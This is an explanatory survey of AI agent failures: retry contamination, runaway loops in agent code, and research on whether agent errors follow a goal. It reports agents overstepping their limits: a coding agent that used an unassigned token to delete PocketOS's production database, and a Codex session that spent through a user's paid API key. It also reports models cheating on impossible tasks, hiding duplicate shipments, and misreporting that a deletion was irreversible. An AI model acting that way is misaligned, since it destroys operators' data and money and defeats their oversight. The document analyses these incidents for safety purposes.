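Yang tested the model on published results from Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent solved 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it should have solved 98.6% within three (1 − 0.239³). The contamination formula gives 81.2% if an agent that has failed once has an 11.3% chance of success on each later attempt (*p*₁ = 0.113). Assuming that each attempt takes eight steps, the failure rate per step rises about sevenfold after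 the first failed attempt, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

With those values, the results of the two kinds of retry quickly diverge. The last column of the table shows another possible explanation, in which the history does no harm, but the agent cannot solve 18.8% of the problems and solves each of the others 93.7% of the time.

| Attempts | Independent | Contaminated | Some problems impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
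| 1 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91.9% | 81.2% |

To reach a 90% success rate, an operator would need two independent attempts or nine contaminated ones. If some problems are impossible, no number of attempts would be enough.

Verdent's results do not show which of the last two columns is right. Yang reports a fitting error below 0.001, but chose *p*₁ to match the 81.2%, so a close fit was certain. Yang's 30,000 simulated trials also matched the formula, but they used the same assumptions, so they confirm only the algebra. Agents that start afresh after each failure fall even further short of the prediction for independent attempts. One of them, USEagent, solved 49.5% of problems within five attempts instead of the predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes that shortfall to differences in problem difficulty, which could also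 explain Verdent's.

It is also unclear whether Verdent's agent kept its failed attempts in the history, as Yang assumes. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* defines the second figure only as problems solved "within up to three attempts", and Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a guide to coding scores, compares the measure to a developer who rolls back and tries again. A proper test would run the same agent on the same problems twice, once keeping the history and once clearing it. Until someone does this, the formula is useful for estimating the effect of contamination, but Vending-Bench is better evidence that contamination happens.

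### A restart loop in Codex

The scaffold can also get stuck in a loop while managing the history. In July 2026, a user of OpenAI's Codex described such a case on the company's forum in a post titled *GPT-5.6*. The user had asked for images, among other work. The logs recorded about 25,660 calls but no finished images, and the user's allowance ran out in under 16 hours.

One session had started 76 times. The logs also contained 399 history compactions in a day, and some sessions compacted their history 13 or 14 times within a minute. The user concluded that the Codex program on their computer could not keep a stable history and kept restarting. If the user is right, the loop was in the scaffold, because the model does not decide when a session starts or when the scaffold compacts the history.

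This is one user's reading of their own logs, and parts of it need correcting. The user first said 9.31 billion tokens were billed, then withdrew the claim because 97.9% were repeats from the cache. The user also reported one restart every 5.5 minutes, but 76 restarts in 29.3 hours is one every 23 minutes. Restarts alone probably do not explain the number of calls. The user counted about 280 session launches, or roughly 90 calls per session, and noted that the sessions kept checking whether an image was ready. The restarts may have stopped the work from finishing while this checking used up the allowance.

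The user asked OpenAI whether anything stops a session after thousands of calls without a result. Such a limit would have to persist across restarts and count results as well as calls.

### Clearing the history and other remedies

In Yang's model, clearing the history before each retry always helps. It raises the chance of success by

(1 − *p*₀)[(1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1) − (1 − *p*₀)^(*K* − 1)]

which is positive whenever *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀ and there is at least one retry. With Verdent's figures, three attempts would solve 98.6% of the problems instead of 81.2%, or 21% more. This follows from the assumption that a failed attempt does nothing but harm. In practice it often contains the error message that explains what to change. GLM-5.3-Flash could send out the last three units because it had just read that there were only three.

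Clearing the history also removes the record of what the agent has done. This matters little in a coding test, where the scaffold can restore the original files. But an agent that forgets an order for drinks may place it again, as may one that forgets renting five servers. A compromise is to start the retry with a short history that the scaffold writes itself:

```
history = [instructions, task, actions_done, last_error]
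```

The scaffold fills in `actions_done` from its own log of tool calls and leaves out the model's explanations. After Sonnet's failed attempt to fill the machine, the new history would have contained an order, a delivery date and an error, but no theory about a system failure. The model could have misread the date again, but it would have had another chance to read it correctly.

Notes can undo the benefit of clearing the history. Agents in both versions of Vending-Bench can save notes that remain after the history is cleared, so a false statement saved there will return every time. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had written a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, where a choice made once can carry over into later work. A scaffold that clears the history therefore also needs a way to select which notes to keep.

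Restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, keeps more of the good work. But it loses everything after the copy, and someone has to know when the error began to choose the right checkpoint. In Sonnet's case, a checkpoint from message 200 would have been useless because the search for an emergency contact had started by message 190. Going back further loses more work. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't reverse what has happened outside the agent. E-mails have been sent, fees have been paid, and goods that were in transit at the checkpoint may now be in storage. The agent has to update its information about these changes before it continues.

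Outside checks deal with the false belief itself. Before passing on an instruction to fill the machine, the scaffold could look up the order and return "in transit, expected later today". This takes an extra query each time, and a programmer has to foresee which facts will matter. The answer also needs a timestamp. Haiku checked its inventory once and got a correct result, but the result was soon out of date, and the model relied on it for months.

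A check may also correct only the current step. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, repeated its impossible requests five days after the simulator had rejected them. Shi and colleagues suggest testing explicit checks of this kind together with ways to make corrections last. Some beliefs have no record to check against. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the model attributed poor sales to the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new one. An inventory query could have shown that the machine was badly stocked, but the model would first have had to treat its explanation as uncertain, or the scaffold would have had to run the query automatically.

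## From a blocked step to a deleted database: PocketOS, 2026

Even in a short run, an agent can do serious damage if one of its tool calls reaches a live system. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a login problem blocked its work in a test environment, the agent found an access token that PocketOS had created for another purpose and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

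A single request caused the damage, so no limit on steps or spending would have prevented it. The agent also got past an obstacle by using a token that nobody had given it for the job. This looks more like pursuing a goal than renting the same servers several times does.

### The chain of tool calls

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, set out the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. Simplified, it looks like this:

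```
run(staging_task)                  # error: credential mismatch
search(files, "token")             # finds a token for web domains
railway.volumeDelete(volume_id)    # deletes the production data
```

The agent was working in "staging", a copy of the software for trying out changes. After the login error, it looked for a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. In its last call, the agent told Railway to delete a volume, the virtual disk that held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

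| Link in the chain | Condition that let it pass |
|---|---|
| The agent goes on after the login error | The scaffold did not make it stop and ask |
| It finds the token | The token was in a file it could read |
| The token works on a storage volume | The token gave access to the whole account |
| Railway deletes the volume | The request needed no confirmation and took effect at once |
| The recent backups disappear from view | Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, as far as the customer could see |

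Crane accepts the second of these as PocketOS's own mistake. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he said, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

Crane and Railway disagree about the third. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A project token might not have helped much, because PocketOS needed the token to manage live domains. Apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, none of the options Abdelwahab lists separates permission to change a domain from permission to delete a volume.

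On the fourth, Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so the owner could undo them. The older interface that the agent called had no such delay. Railway has since added one and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Cursor had made no public statement when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) covered the recovery a few days later. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. But in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion, a reply apparently from staff says that Cursor's protection for files outside the project does not cover terminal commands. If the user has turned on the Auto-Run setting, the agent runs destructive commands without confirmation.

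Crane does not mention whether PocketOS used Auto-Run. A list of forbidden commands might have missed this one anyway, because the agent used `curl`, an ordinary program for sending web requests, and put the instruction to delete inside the request.

### About two days without recent data

Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, gives 30 hours. That figure seems to come from Crane's post, where it is the time that had passed since the deletion. Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. The complete outage was shorter than 30 hours, but the recent data was missing for about two days. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars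 from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday 26 April, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). However, Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months, and on 4 May *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still described a recovery from the three-month-old backup. Both accounts match Crane's post, which he wrote before the recovery. Railway says the customer has "all their data", and Crane has publicly confirmed that the company recovered it. PC Gamer says Railway restored a more recent backup, so the last changes before the deletion could be missing, but neither side has reported such a gap.

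The backups had survived. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed them, because Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the call only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster. The recovery took 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request.

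### Narrow tokens, approvals and delays

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation for deletions that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would not achieve this, since an agent can type the name too. Approval by text message would, provided the agent cannot read the owner's messages. A provider could combine approval with a narrower token and a delay:

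```
def delete_volume(token, volume):
    if not token.allows("delete", volume): return "refused"
    if volume.is_production and not owner_approves(volume):
        return "refused"
    schedule_delete(volume, delay_hours=48)    # backups wait too
```

The first check would have blocked the domain token. The second covers an agent that has permission to delete volumes but picks the wrong volume. This check applies only to production because many companies run scripts that delete temporary databases overnight, when nobody is awake to approve the deletions. The delay gives the owner time to reverse a mistake that passes both checks, though the service may be offline until they do. It helps only if someone notices the mistake within two days, as Crane did in this case, contacting Railway within ten minutes.

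These checks have to cover every route to the data. Railway also offers a newer connection for agents, with short-lived logins and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue", but that is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the data. At PocketOS, the agent used a token from the disk to send its request directly to the older interface.

Some owners have left the agent as it is and protected the data instead. Chandler describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course site, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, responded with more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion, none of which depends on knowing why the agent deleted the database.

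### What the "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane calls the reply "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines called it a confession.

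The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by continuing the text in its context. The agent's context included the deletion, a set of safety rules and a question from the owner, so an apology citing the rules was likely whatever caused the deletion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that models explain their answers without access to information about how they produced them.

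AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT, in a new conversation, to apologise for having recommended a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained where its reasoning had gone wrong, although it had never given the advice.

The PocketOS agent did delete a volume, and its history probably still contained the calls, so parts of its reply have a better basis. Someone could confirm from a log that the agent never opened Railway's documentation or asked permission, but not that it "guessed".

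The reply also overstates what the rules prohibited. The rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, such as overwriting shared code, unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command. A sensible reader would apply the same caution to a database, but the quoted rule does not mention databases. Crane says PocketOS had its own explicit safety rules, but he does not quote one about deleting volumes.

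In July 2025 an agent made by Replit had violated a much clearer instruction. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reports that it wiped a user's database despite being told "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". This agent also listed the rules it had broken. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* points out that the user had scolded it and even asked it to write a grovelling apology letter, so its contrition is no surprise. Briefly's *Why You Can't Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* notes that the agent also wrongly said the deletion could not be rolled back. An owner who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

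Still, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations help predict what a model will do. They can also suggest what to test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts something as a cause of a decision only if adding it changes the decision. A faithful explanation mentions the addition when the decision changes and leaves it out otherwise. To test the PocketOS reply, one could put Railway's documentation into the agent's history before the deletion. If the agent still deleted the volume, its failure to read the documentation would not explain much.

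### Two readings of the same three calls

On one reading, the agent kept pursuing its task even when that meant breaking its rules. When it was blocked, it looked for a workaround, took a token meant for another purpose and did something drastic that its rules were supposed to prevent. If this reading is right, the agent should behave similarly when it meets different obstacles in other tasks.

On the other reading, the agent took a series of steps that were each plausible on their own. Looking for a missing login is ordinary debugging, and a token in the company's files can look like one the agent is allowed to use. Deleting a test volume and starting again is a common way to fix a faulty setup. The critical mistake was assuming that the volume belonged only to staging, and none of the steps required an aim beyond fixing the latest error.

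The published facts fit both readings. To separate them, a researcher could restart the agent many times from the moment after the login error, changing one condition at a time:

| Change | If it pursues the task past prohibitions | If it takes locally plausible steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gets around the block in most runs, by various routes | Sometimes asks, sometimes retries, occasionally deletes |
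| No token in the files | Looks for another way in | Often reports the problem |
| Volume clearly labelled "production" | Deletes it anyway or tries another bypass | Leaves it alone |
| A rule that names volume deletion | Looks for a way around the rule | Usually obeys it |

This could take many runs. If the agent deletes the volume once in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 50 runs has a 95% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 runs. The frequency matters because the news covers runs that destroy a company's database but not runs in which the agent asks for the right password.

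Nobody has published such a test for PocketOS, but Anthropic had examined the same model's behaviour before releasing it in February. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model lacked a GitHub login, found a token it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. In another, it used a Slack token it had found to post a message from its user's account. When Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks in a graphical interface, it often invented workarounds, even when its instructions discouraged them. These results favour the first reading, because the model got around obstacles in several quite different tasks.

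Other results favour the second. On impossible coding tasks, the model cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions, but 23% when asked to report an infeasible task. A model determined to finish no matter what should have been harder to dissuade. The model was also more cautious than its predecessor in tests that included deleting data volumes. Anthropic used another model to review several hundred thousand transcripts from training and saw no sign of "unexpected coherent goals", though the model was still changing at that stage. Anthropic warns that the average scores from its automated behaviour audit cannot reliably distinguish erratic behaviour from a coherent trend.

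Each of the two readings may therefore explain part of the accident. Opus 4.6 seems to have tended to get around missing permissions, which could explain the search and the use of the token. This tendency explains the deletion less well, since destroying the production data did nothing for a task in staging. The simpler explanation for the deletion is a mistake about what the volume contained.

### The Codex session that used a paid key

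In July 2026 a user of OpenAI's Codex reported a case that looks even more purposeful. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes how the user split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions on a fixed-price subscription and told each one to keep working until its batch was complete. One session wrote scripts that read an API key from the settings file of the user's app and sent the work to OpenAI's metered service, which charges for each request. On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453. The scripts could also use Google's Gemini with a second key. Google billed the user too, but the user can't tell how much of that bill came from the agent.

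From the outside, this looks like an agent acquiring resources, as some theories expect goal-directed agents to do. When its allowance ran out, it found more computing that somebody else would pay for. The key was several levels above the session's own folder.

The order of events is less certain than this suggests. The user says the session wrote the scripts after reaching its limit. But in the post's line numbering, the first script appears at the start of a transcript of about 4,400 lines, and the limit notice appears at the very end. A session that had reached its limit would also normally get no more replies from the model, so it probably could not have written a 612-line program. The transcript starts partway through a script, so an earlier limit notice may be missing. But if the scripts came first, the limit did not prompt them, and the agent may have picked the paid service because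 it was a convenient way to process a large batch.

The user's evidence also ties the spending closely to the task. The agent wrote one script that would not run until an earlier stage had produced all 1,367 of its results, and another to check the finished work. The post doesn't describe any attempt to save the key for later or to obtain more capacity than the job needed. The instructions banned the ChatGPT website but did not mention the paid service, so using it did not break a stated rule.

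Running the task repeatedly with different obstacles would help here too. If the agent wrote the same scripts with plenty of allowance left, the limit could not be the reason it wrote them. With the keys removed, an agent that seeks resources should look for others, while one that only used what was convenient should carry on with the subscription and stop at the limit. A third version would add a ban on paid services. Someone replying to the post had seen Codex switch between ways of connecting to GitHub when one failed, and found this useful. The same habit could explain the use of the paid key, without any tendency to acquire money or computing for its own sake.

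The user now tells agents to avoid paid services and to stop at a usage limit, but a prompt cannot enforce either rule. The July bill came to $812.47 despite the account's existing $600 monthly spending limit, which seems to have worked only as an alert. Codex's request log did not show the paid calls because separate programs had made them. OpenAI staff apologised in the thread and said they were reviewing the case. Until the key itself has a hard limit, the safest course is to keep the key where the agent cannot read it.

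## How often agent code lacks an effective limit: a scan of 6,549 projects

Published accidents are a poor guide to how many agents have the same fault, because failures that cost little money rarely become public. Hou and colleagues instead wrote a program to search the source code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that nothing is certain to stop. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the sample. Other researchers have read records of agents at work and found repeated steps to be far more common, but those figures measure how agents behaved, not whether their code lacked a limit.

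### A loop that only the model can end

Hou and colleagues do not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit, and their main example shows why. It comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. One part of it handles requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. In simplified form:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
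    reply = model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(reply)
            messages.append(call.arguments)
        else:
            break
return reply
```

Each reply from the model has a `finish_reason` label, which is "tool_calls" when the reply contains a tool call. If the tool call is for a web search, the program adds two messages to the history and calls the model again. The program repeats this until a reply contains no tool call.

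The `break` near the end exits only the inner `for` loop, so the outer loop continues. If the model calls some other tool, the program adds nothing to the history and sends the same messages again. A function with "limit check" in its name wraps the code that starts the loop, so it runs once per request and cannot count the passes.

The model usually ends this loop by itself. If each pass independently had an even chance of being the last, the chance of needing more than 20 passes would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. But if a question leads the model to ask for another search every time, the loop never ends. If one request in 1,000 contained such a question, a service with 10,000 requests a day would start about ten endless loops daily, which a limit of 20 passes would stop.

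### How the detector works

A search for the word `while` would miss many of these loops. In LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, a developer declares which steps can follow which, and the toolkit runs the loop. In AutoGen, a similar toolkit, two agents can keep replying to each other without any loop in the developer's code.

The detector therefore first translates each project into a common format that covers eight such toolkits, or frameworks. Model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, exits and limits each have their own label, which is the same for every framework. The detector then draws a graph of which points in the code can lead to which others, and looks for feedback paths, which are groups of points where each can be reached from all the others.

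The detector checks whether a strong limit covers the whole of each path that can repeat a costly action or keep adding to stored data. A limit on each agent's own steps would not be enough for a case like the $47,000 conversation, because the exchange between the agents would still have no limit.

This analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then read a short extract of each candidate's code and discarded those that seemed harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these separately, agreed on 94.6% and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops with limits in places that were hard for the detector to read, such as a framework's default setting.

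### What the 68 loops have in common

| What repeats without a limit | Loops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 | 25.0% |
| Tool calls | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 20.6% |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 10.3% |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 | 7.4% |

By definition, all 68 loops lack a strong limit. The other causes overlap. In 28 loops, retrying depends on a tool's result, in 26, stopping depends on the model's output, and 23 lack an exit they should have.

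Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the loops could run up charges for model calls, and 65 could tie up the model and make other users wait. Only 19 could fill the context window. In the other 49, each pass probably costs about the same, so the bill would grow in proportion to the number of passes, more slowly than in a conversation that resends a growing history.

LiteRAG, a small project, has a retry loop that asks a model for a plan and tries again if it cannot read the answer. The code discards the error message, so the model may never be told what was wrong with its format. When a customer service assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA gets an empty reply from its model, it adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history, as though the user had written it, and calls the model again inside `while True`. Another empty reply triggers the same message, and the program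 doesn't count the attempts.

### Limits that frameworks already provide

The main frameworks have long offered ways to stop such loops. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the guide to its agent-building kit, describes a setting called `max_turns`, which ends the run with an error when the agent exceeds it. LangGraph has a similar limit on steps. One of the user complaints that Hou and colleagues cite is titled "Agent infinite looping until recursion limit error is hit", which describes a limit stopping a loop.

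Even so, LangGraph projects account for 23 of the 68 loops and AutoGen projects for 22. The paper does not report how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework, so these counts don't show that those two are riskier than the others. They do show that a framework can offer a limit that doesn't cover every loop.

A limit can be ineffective because of where the loop is. LangGraph counts workflow steps, so a `while True` loop inside a single step doesn't raise the count, however often it repeats. NVIDIA's loop appears to be of this kind.

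Developers can also raise the limit. LangChain's LangGraph help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains that a run often reaches the limit because of an infinite loop, but that a complex workflow may reach it naturally, in which case the developer can set a higher number. The error is the same in both cases, so a developer may mistake an infinite loop for a complex workflow, raise the limit, and pay for a longer loop.

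AutoGen leaves more to the developer. Microsoft, which created it, warns in the documentation that "a run can go on forever" and offers stopping conditions that developers can join with AND or OR. Joining "stop after 20 messages" and "stop when an agent writes DONE" with OR sets a hard limit. With AND, the run continues past 20 messages until an agent writes DONE, so only the model can end it. The conditions also reset after each run, so a program that restarts a failed conversation gets another 20 messages each time.

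AG2 grew out of AutoGen, and its *Ending a chat* lists seven ways for a conversation to end. One caps the number of turns, and another caps the number of automatic replies. Most of the others depend on what an agent or a person writes, or on which agent speaks next, so a developer could set up several of them and still have no hard limit.

Hou and colleagues want frameworks to apply a default budget to the whole feedback path and to warn about any loop the budget doesn't cover. Such a warning is practical, since their detector analyzes a project in about four seconds without the language model and 31 seconds with it.

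### How far to trust the 0.7%

The figure is probably too low, even for the projects in the sample. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues gave the same task to two other methods, both using GPT-5.5. Codex searched whole projects and found 50 of the 68 loops. A simpler method that sent the model one file at a time found 23. The comparison favored the detector, because the list of 68 came from its reports. All three methods had three minutes per project, and Codex ran out of time or failed in 75 projects.

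The two methods also flagged 239 other places in the code, and the researchers confirmed seven of these as loops the detector had missed. Even if all seven were in projects not already on the list, the share would rise only to 0.8%. But this comparison covered only the 264 projects where the detector had already found a candidate, so no other method searched the remaining 6,285.

GPT-5.5 may also have discarded some real failures. Hou and colleagues repeated the filtering twice on the same 340 candidates, and the later runs missed four and eight of the confirmed loops. The second run kept 73 candidates, including 64 of the confirmed loops. At most six of the other nine were known false alarms, so the second run kept at least three candidates that the first had discarded. They do not say whether anyone reviewed these additional candidates.

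The choice of projects matters more than either problem. The sample contains only public Python projects built with one of the eight frameworks, most of which come with some kind of limit. It leaves out loops written entirely by hand and the private code of companies like the one in the $50,000 ledger case. Both may lack limits more often, but the scan cannot show whether they do.

A missing limit is a hazard, but many hazards never cause an accident. The 68 confirmations come from reading code. Hou and colleagues do not report observing any of the loops run without stopping, or hearing from any of the developers. A project needed only one star on GitHub to qualify, so some of the 47 projects may have hardly any users. Others may run under a spending cap set with the model's provider, which would limit the loss without appearing in the code.

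A second scan shows how much the result depends on the definition. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) checked 835 configuration files, which list an agent's model, instructions, tools and settings. In 483 of them (57.8%), Liu's program found no tool the model could use to signal that it had finished. For 300 of these, the framework has its own way of ending a run, and another 95 set a maximum number of steps. That leaves 88 files, or 10.5% of the 835, with no visible way to stop.

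This is about 15 times the share that Hou and colleagues found, but Liu measured something different. Under the rule behind the 88, a stop tool is sufficient, even though it works only if the model calls it. A missing step limit triggers a separate warning. A file with a step limit and no stop tool also gets a warning, because the agent will always run to the limit. Hou and colleagues would count that agent as safe, and would count an agent that relies on its stop tool as a possible failure.

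Configuration files also leave out much of what an agent does. Liu checked 50 of the program's error reports by hand, none of them on files for CrewAI, the framework with the most files in the sample. Of the 50, 23 were false because the setting reported missing was in the code or elsewhere in the project. Also searching the accompanying Python code removed all but one of these false reports. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 are false, but the 50 reports checked by hand were about missing instructions, models and step limits, not missing stop tools.

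### Repetition in recorded runs

An agent can also waste time within a limit that works. For example, an agent allowed 50 steps might spend 45 of them on the same failing search. Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases because they can't be detected from the code. Finding them requires examining what agents did.

The study that Meiklejohn summarised is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It found that repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures and not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%, while the opposite mistake, stopping too early, made up 6.2%. The researchers developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 recorded runs, then applied it to the full collection. They divided the list into three groups, covering the design of the system, the way agents work together and the checking of results. Repeating steps and not recognising when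 to stop are both in the design group.

These are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several. They do not mean that 15.7% of runs got stuck.

Later work suggests that repetition is often harmless. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the same list to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. Cemri and Pan worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. More than 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which also used the list, found repetition in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. After restarting a service, an engineer will check the same reading several times to see whether the service recovers, and an agent has the same reason to repeat a check.

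Failing to recognise when to stop was a much worse sign, especially for Kimi-K2, which often looped indefinitely or gave up just before solving the problem. Sebin and colleagues recommend controlling loops from outside the model, with explicit stopping conditions and a detector for repeated tool calls. But by their own figures, a detector that ended a run at the first repeated step would have cut short nearly all of Kimi-K2's successes, so it would need to allow some repeats or check whether the answers are still changing.

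Limits do stop runs in practice. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) tested three agent frameworks, each with two models, on 34 tasks. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. Some of the agents kept repeating failed attempts until they reached a preset maximum number of rounds. Hou and colleagues' detector should not flag those agents, because they had a working limit.

User complaints are closer to a count of accidents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) sorts 944 problems that people reported to 21 projects. In one infinite loop, the agents kept repeating their tasks and the part meant to combine their results never ran. Infinite loops are one of ten types in the largest category. The second most common type in that category has 40 reports, so at most 40 of the 944 reports, or 4.2%, can be infinite loops.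 Runs that stop too early have their own type, as do runs that continue after a valid stop signal.

Broader definitions give higher figures. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) attributes 21.63% of failures to problems with ending a task, but that figure includes tasks that never finish properly for other reasons.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

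| Study | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Projects with an unlimited loop in the code | 6,549 projects | 0.7% |
| Liu | Files with no visible way to stop | 835 configuration files | 10.5% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Repeated steps | All failures in over 1,600 runs | 15.7% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Not recognising when to stop | All failures in over 1,600 runs | 12.4% |
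| Rehman and colleagues | Infinite loops reported by users | 944 reported problems | At most 4.2% |

A runaway requires an agent to get stuck and lack a limit in the same run, but the two studies in the table each count only one of these faults. Cemri and colleagues count an agent that repeats itself 45 times and then hits its limit, while Hou and colleagues count one that runs inside `while True`, even if it finishes after four passes. The table therefore doesn't show that agents get stuck 20 times as often as they lack a limit.

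The 0.7% cannot be turned into a rate of accidents, because none of these studies measures how heavily people use the affected projects. Suppose one run in 1,000 gets stuck, whether or not the code has a limit. If a million runs were spread evenly over the 6,549 projects, about 1,000 would get stuck, including about seven in the 47 projects with an unlimited loop. Some of those seven might get stuck in a different part of the program, where a limit applies. But use is never spread evenly, and if one popular project among the 47 handled half of all the runs, about 500 stuck runs would be in projects with an unlimited loop.

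## Measuring whether AI errors follow a goal: the bias and variance experiments

Source code can show that a loop has no limit, but not whether the agent inside it is pursuing a goal. Another way to look for a goal is to give a model the same task many times and compare its failures. The failures should be similar if the model steadily pursues a wrong goal, and should vary if it merely blunders. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried this on several language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that failures varied more when the models reasoned or acted for longer. They concluded that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics mostly accept the pattern but dispute what it shows about goals.

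### The hot mess hypothesis

The idea comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later became one of the paper's authors. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume instead that a very intelligent system will consistently pursue a single, well-defined goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people, the most intelligent animals, keep changing their aims and undermining their own plans.

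To test whether more intelligent entities are less coherent, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists. Some drew up a list of 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, companies and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

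This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and a sea anemone may seem more coherent than a crow only because people understand more of what it does. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub considers the survey too weak to support the essay's conclusion and argues that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objects that the essay seems to assume only a more coherent agent can harm another, even though people harm less intelligent animals all the time.

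Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipates this objection in the essay, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent is still five times as effective. A hot mess can therefore be dangerous, and the theory is mainly about what kind of danger to expect.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

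A footnote in the essay suggested testing the theory with two standard statistical quantities. Suppose a system should produce the number *t*, its attempts produce various values of *x*, and their mean is *m*. Then

error = average of (*x* − *t*)²

bias² = (*m* − *t*)²

variance = average of (*x* − *m*)²

and the error always equals bias² plus variance. Bias measures how far the typical result is from the target, and variance measures how much the results differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as

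error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the system makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when the mistakes have no consistent direction. With a target of 0, three systems might score as follows:

| Results of repeated attempts | Mean | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
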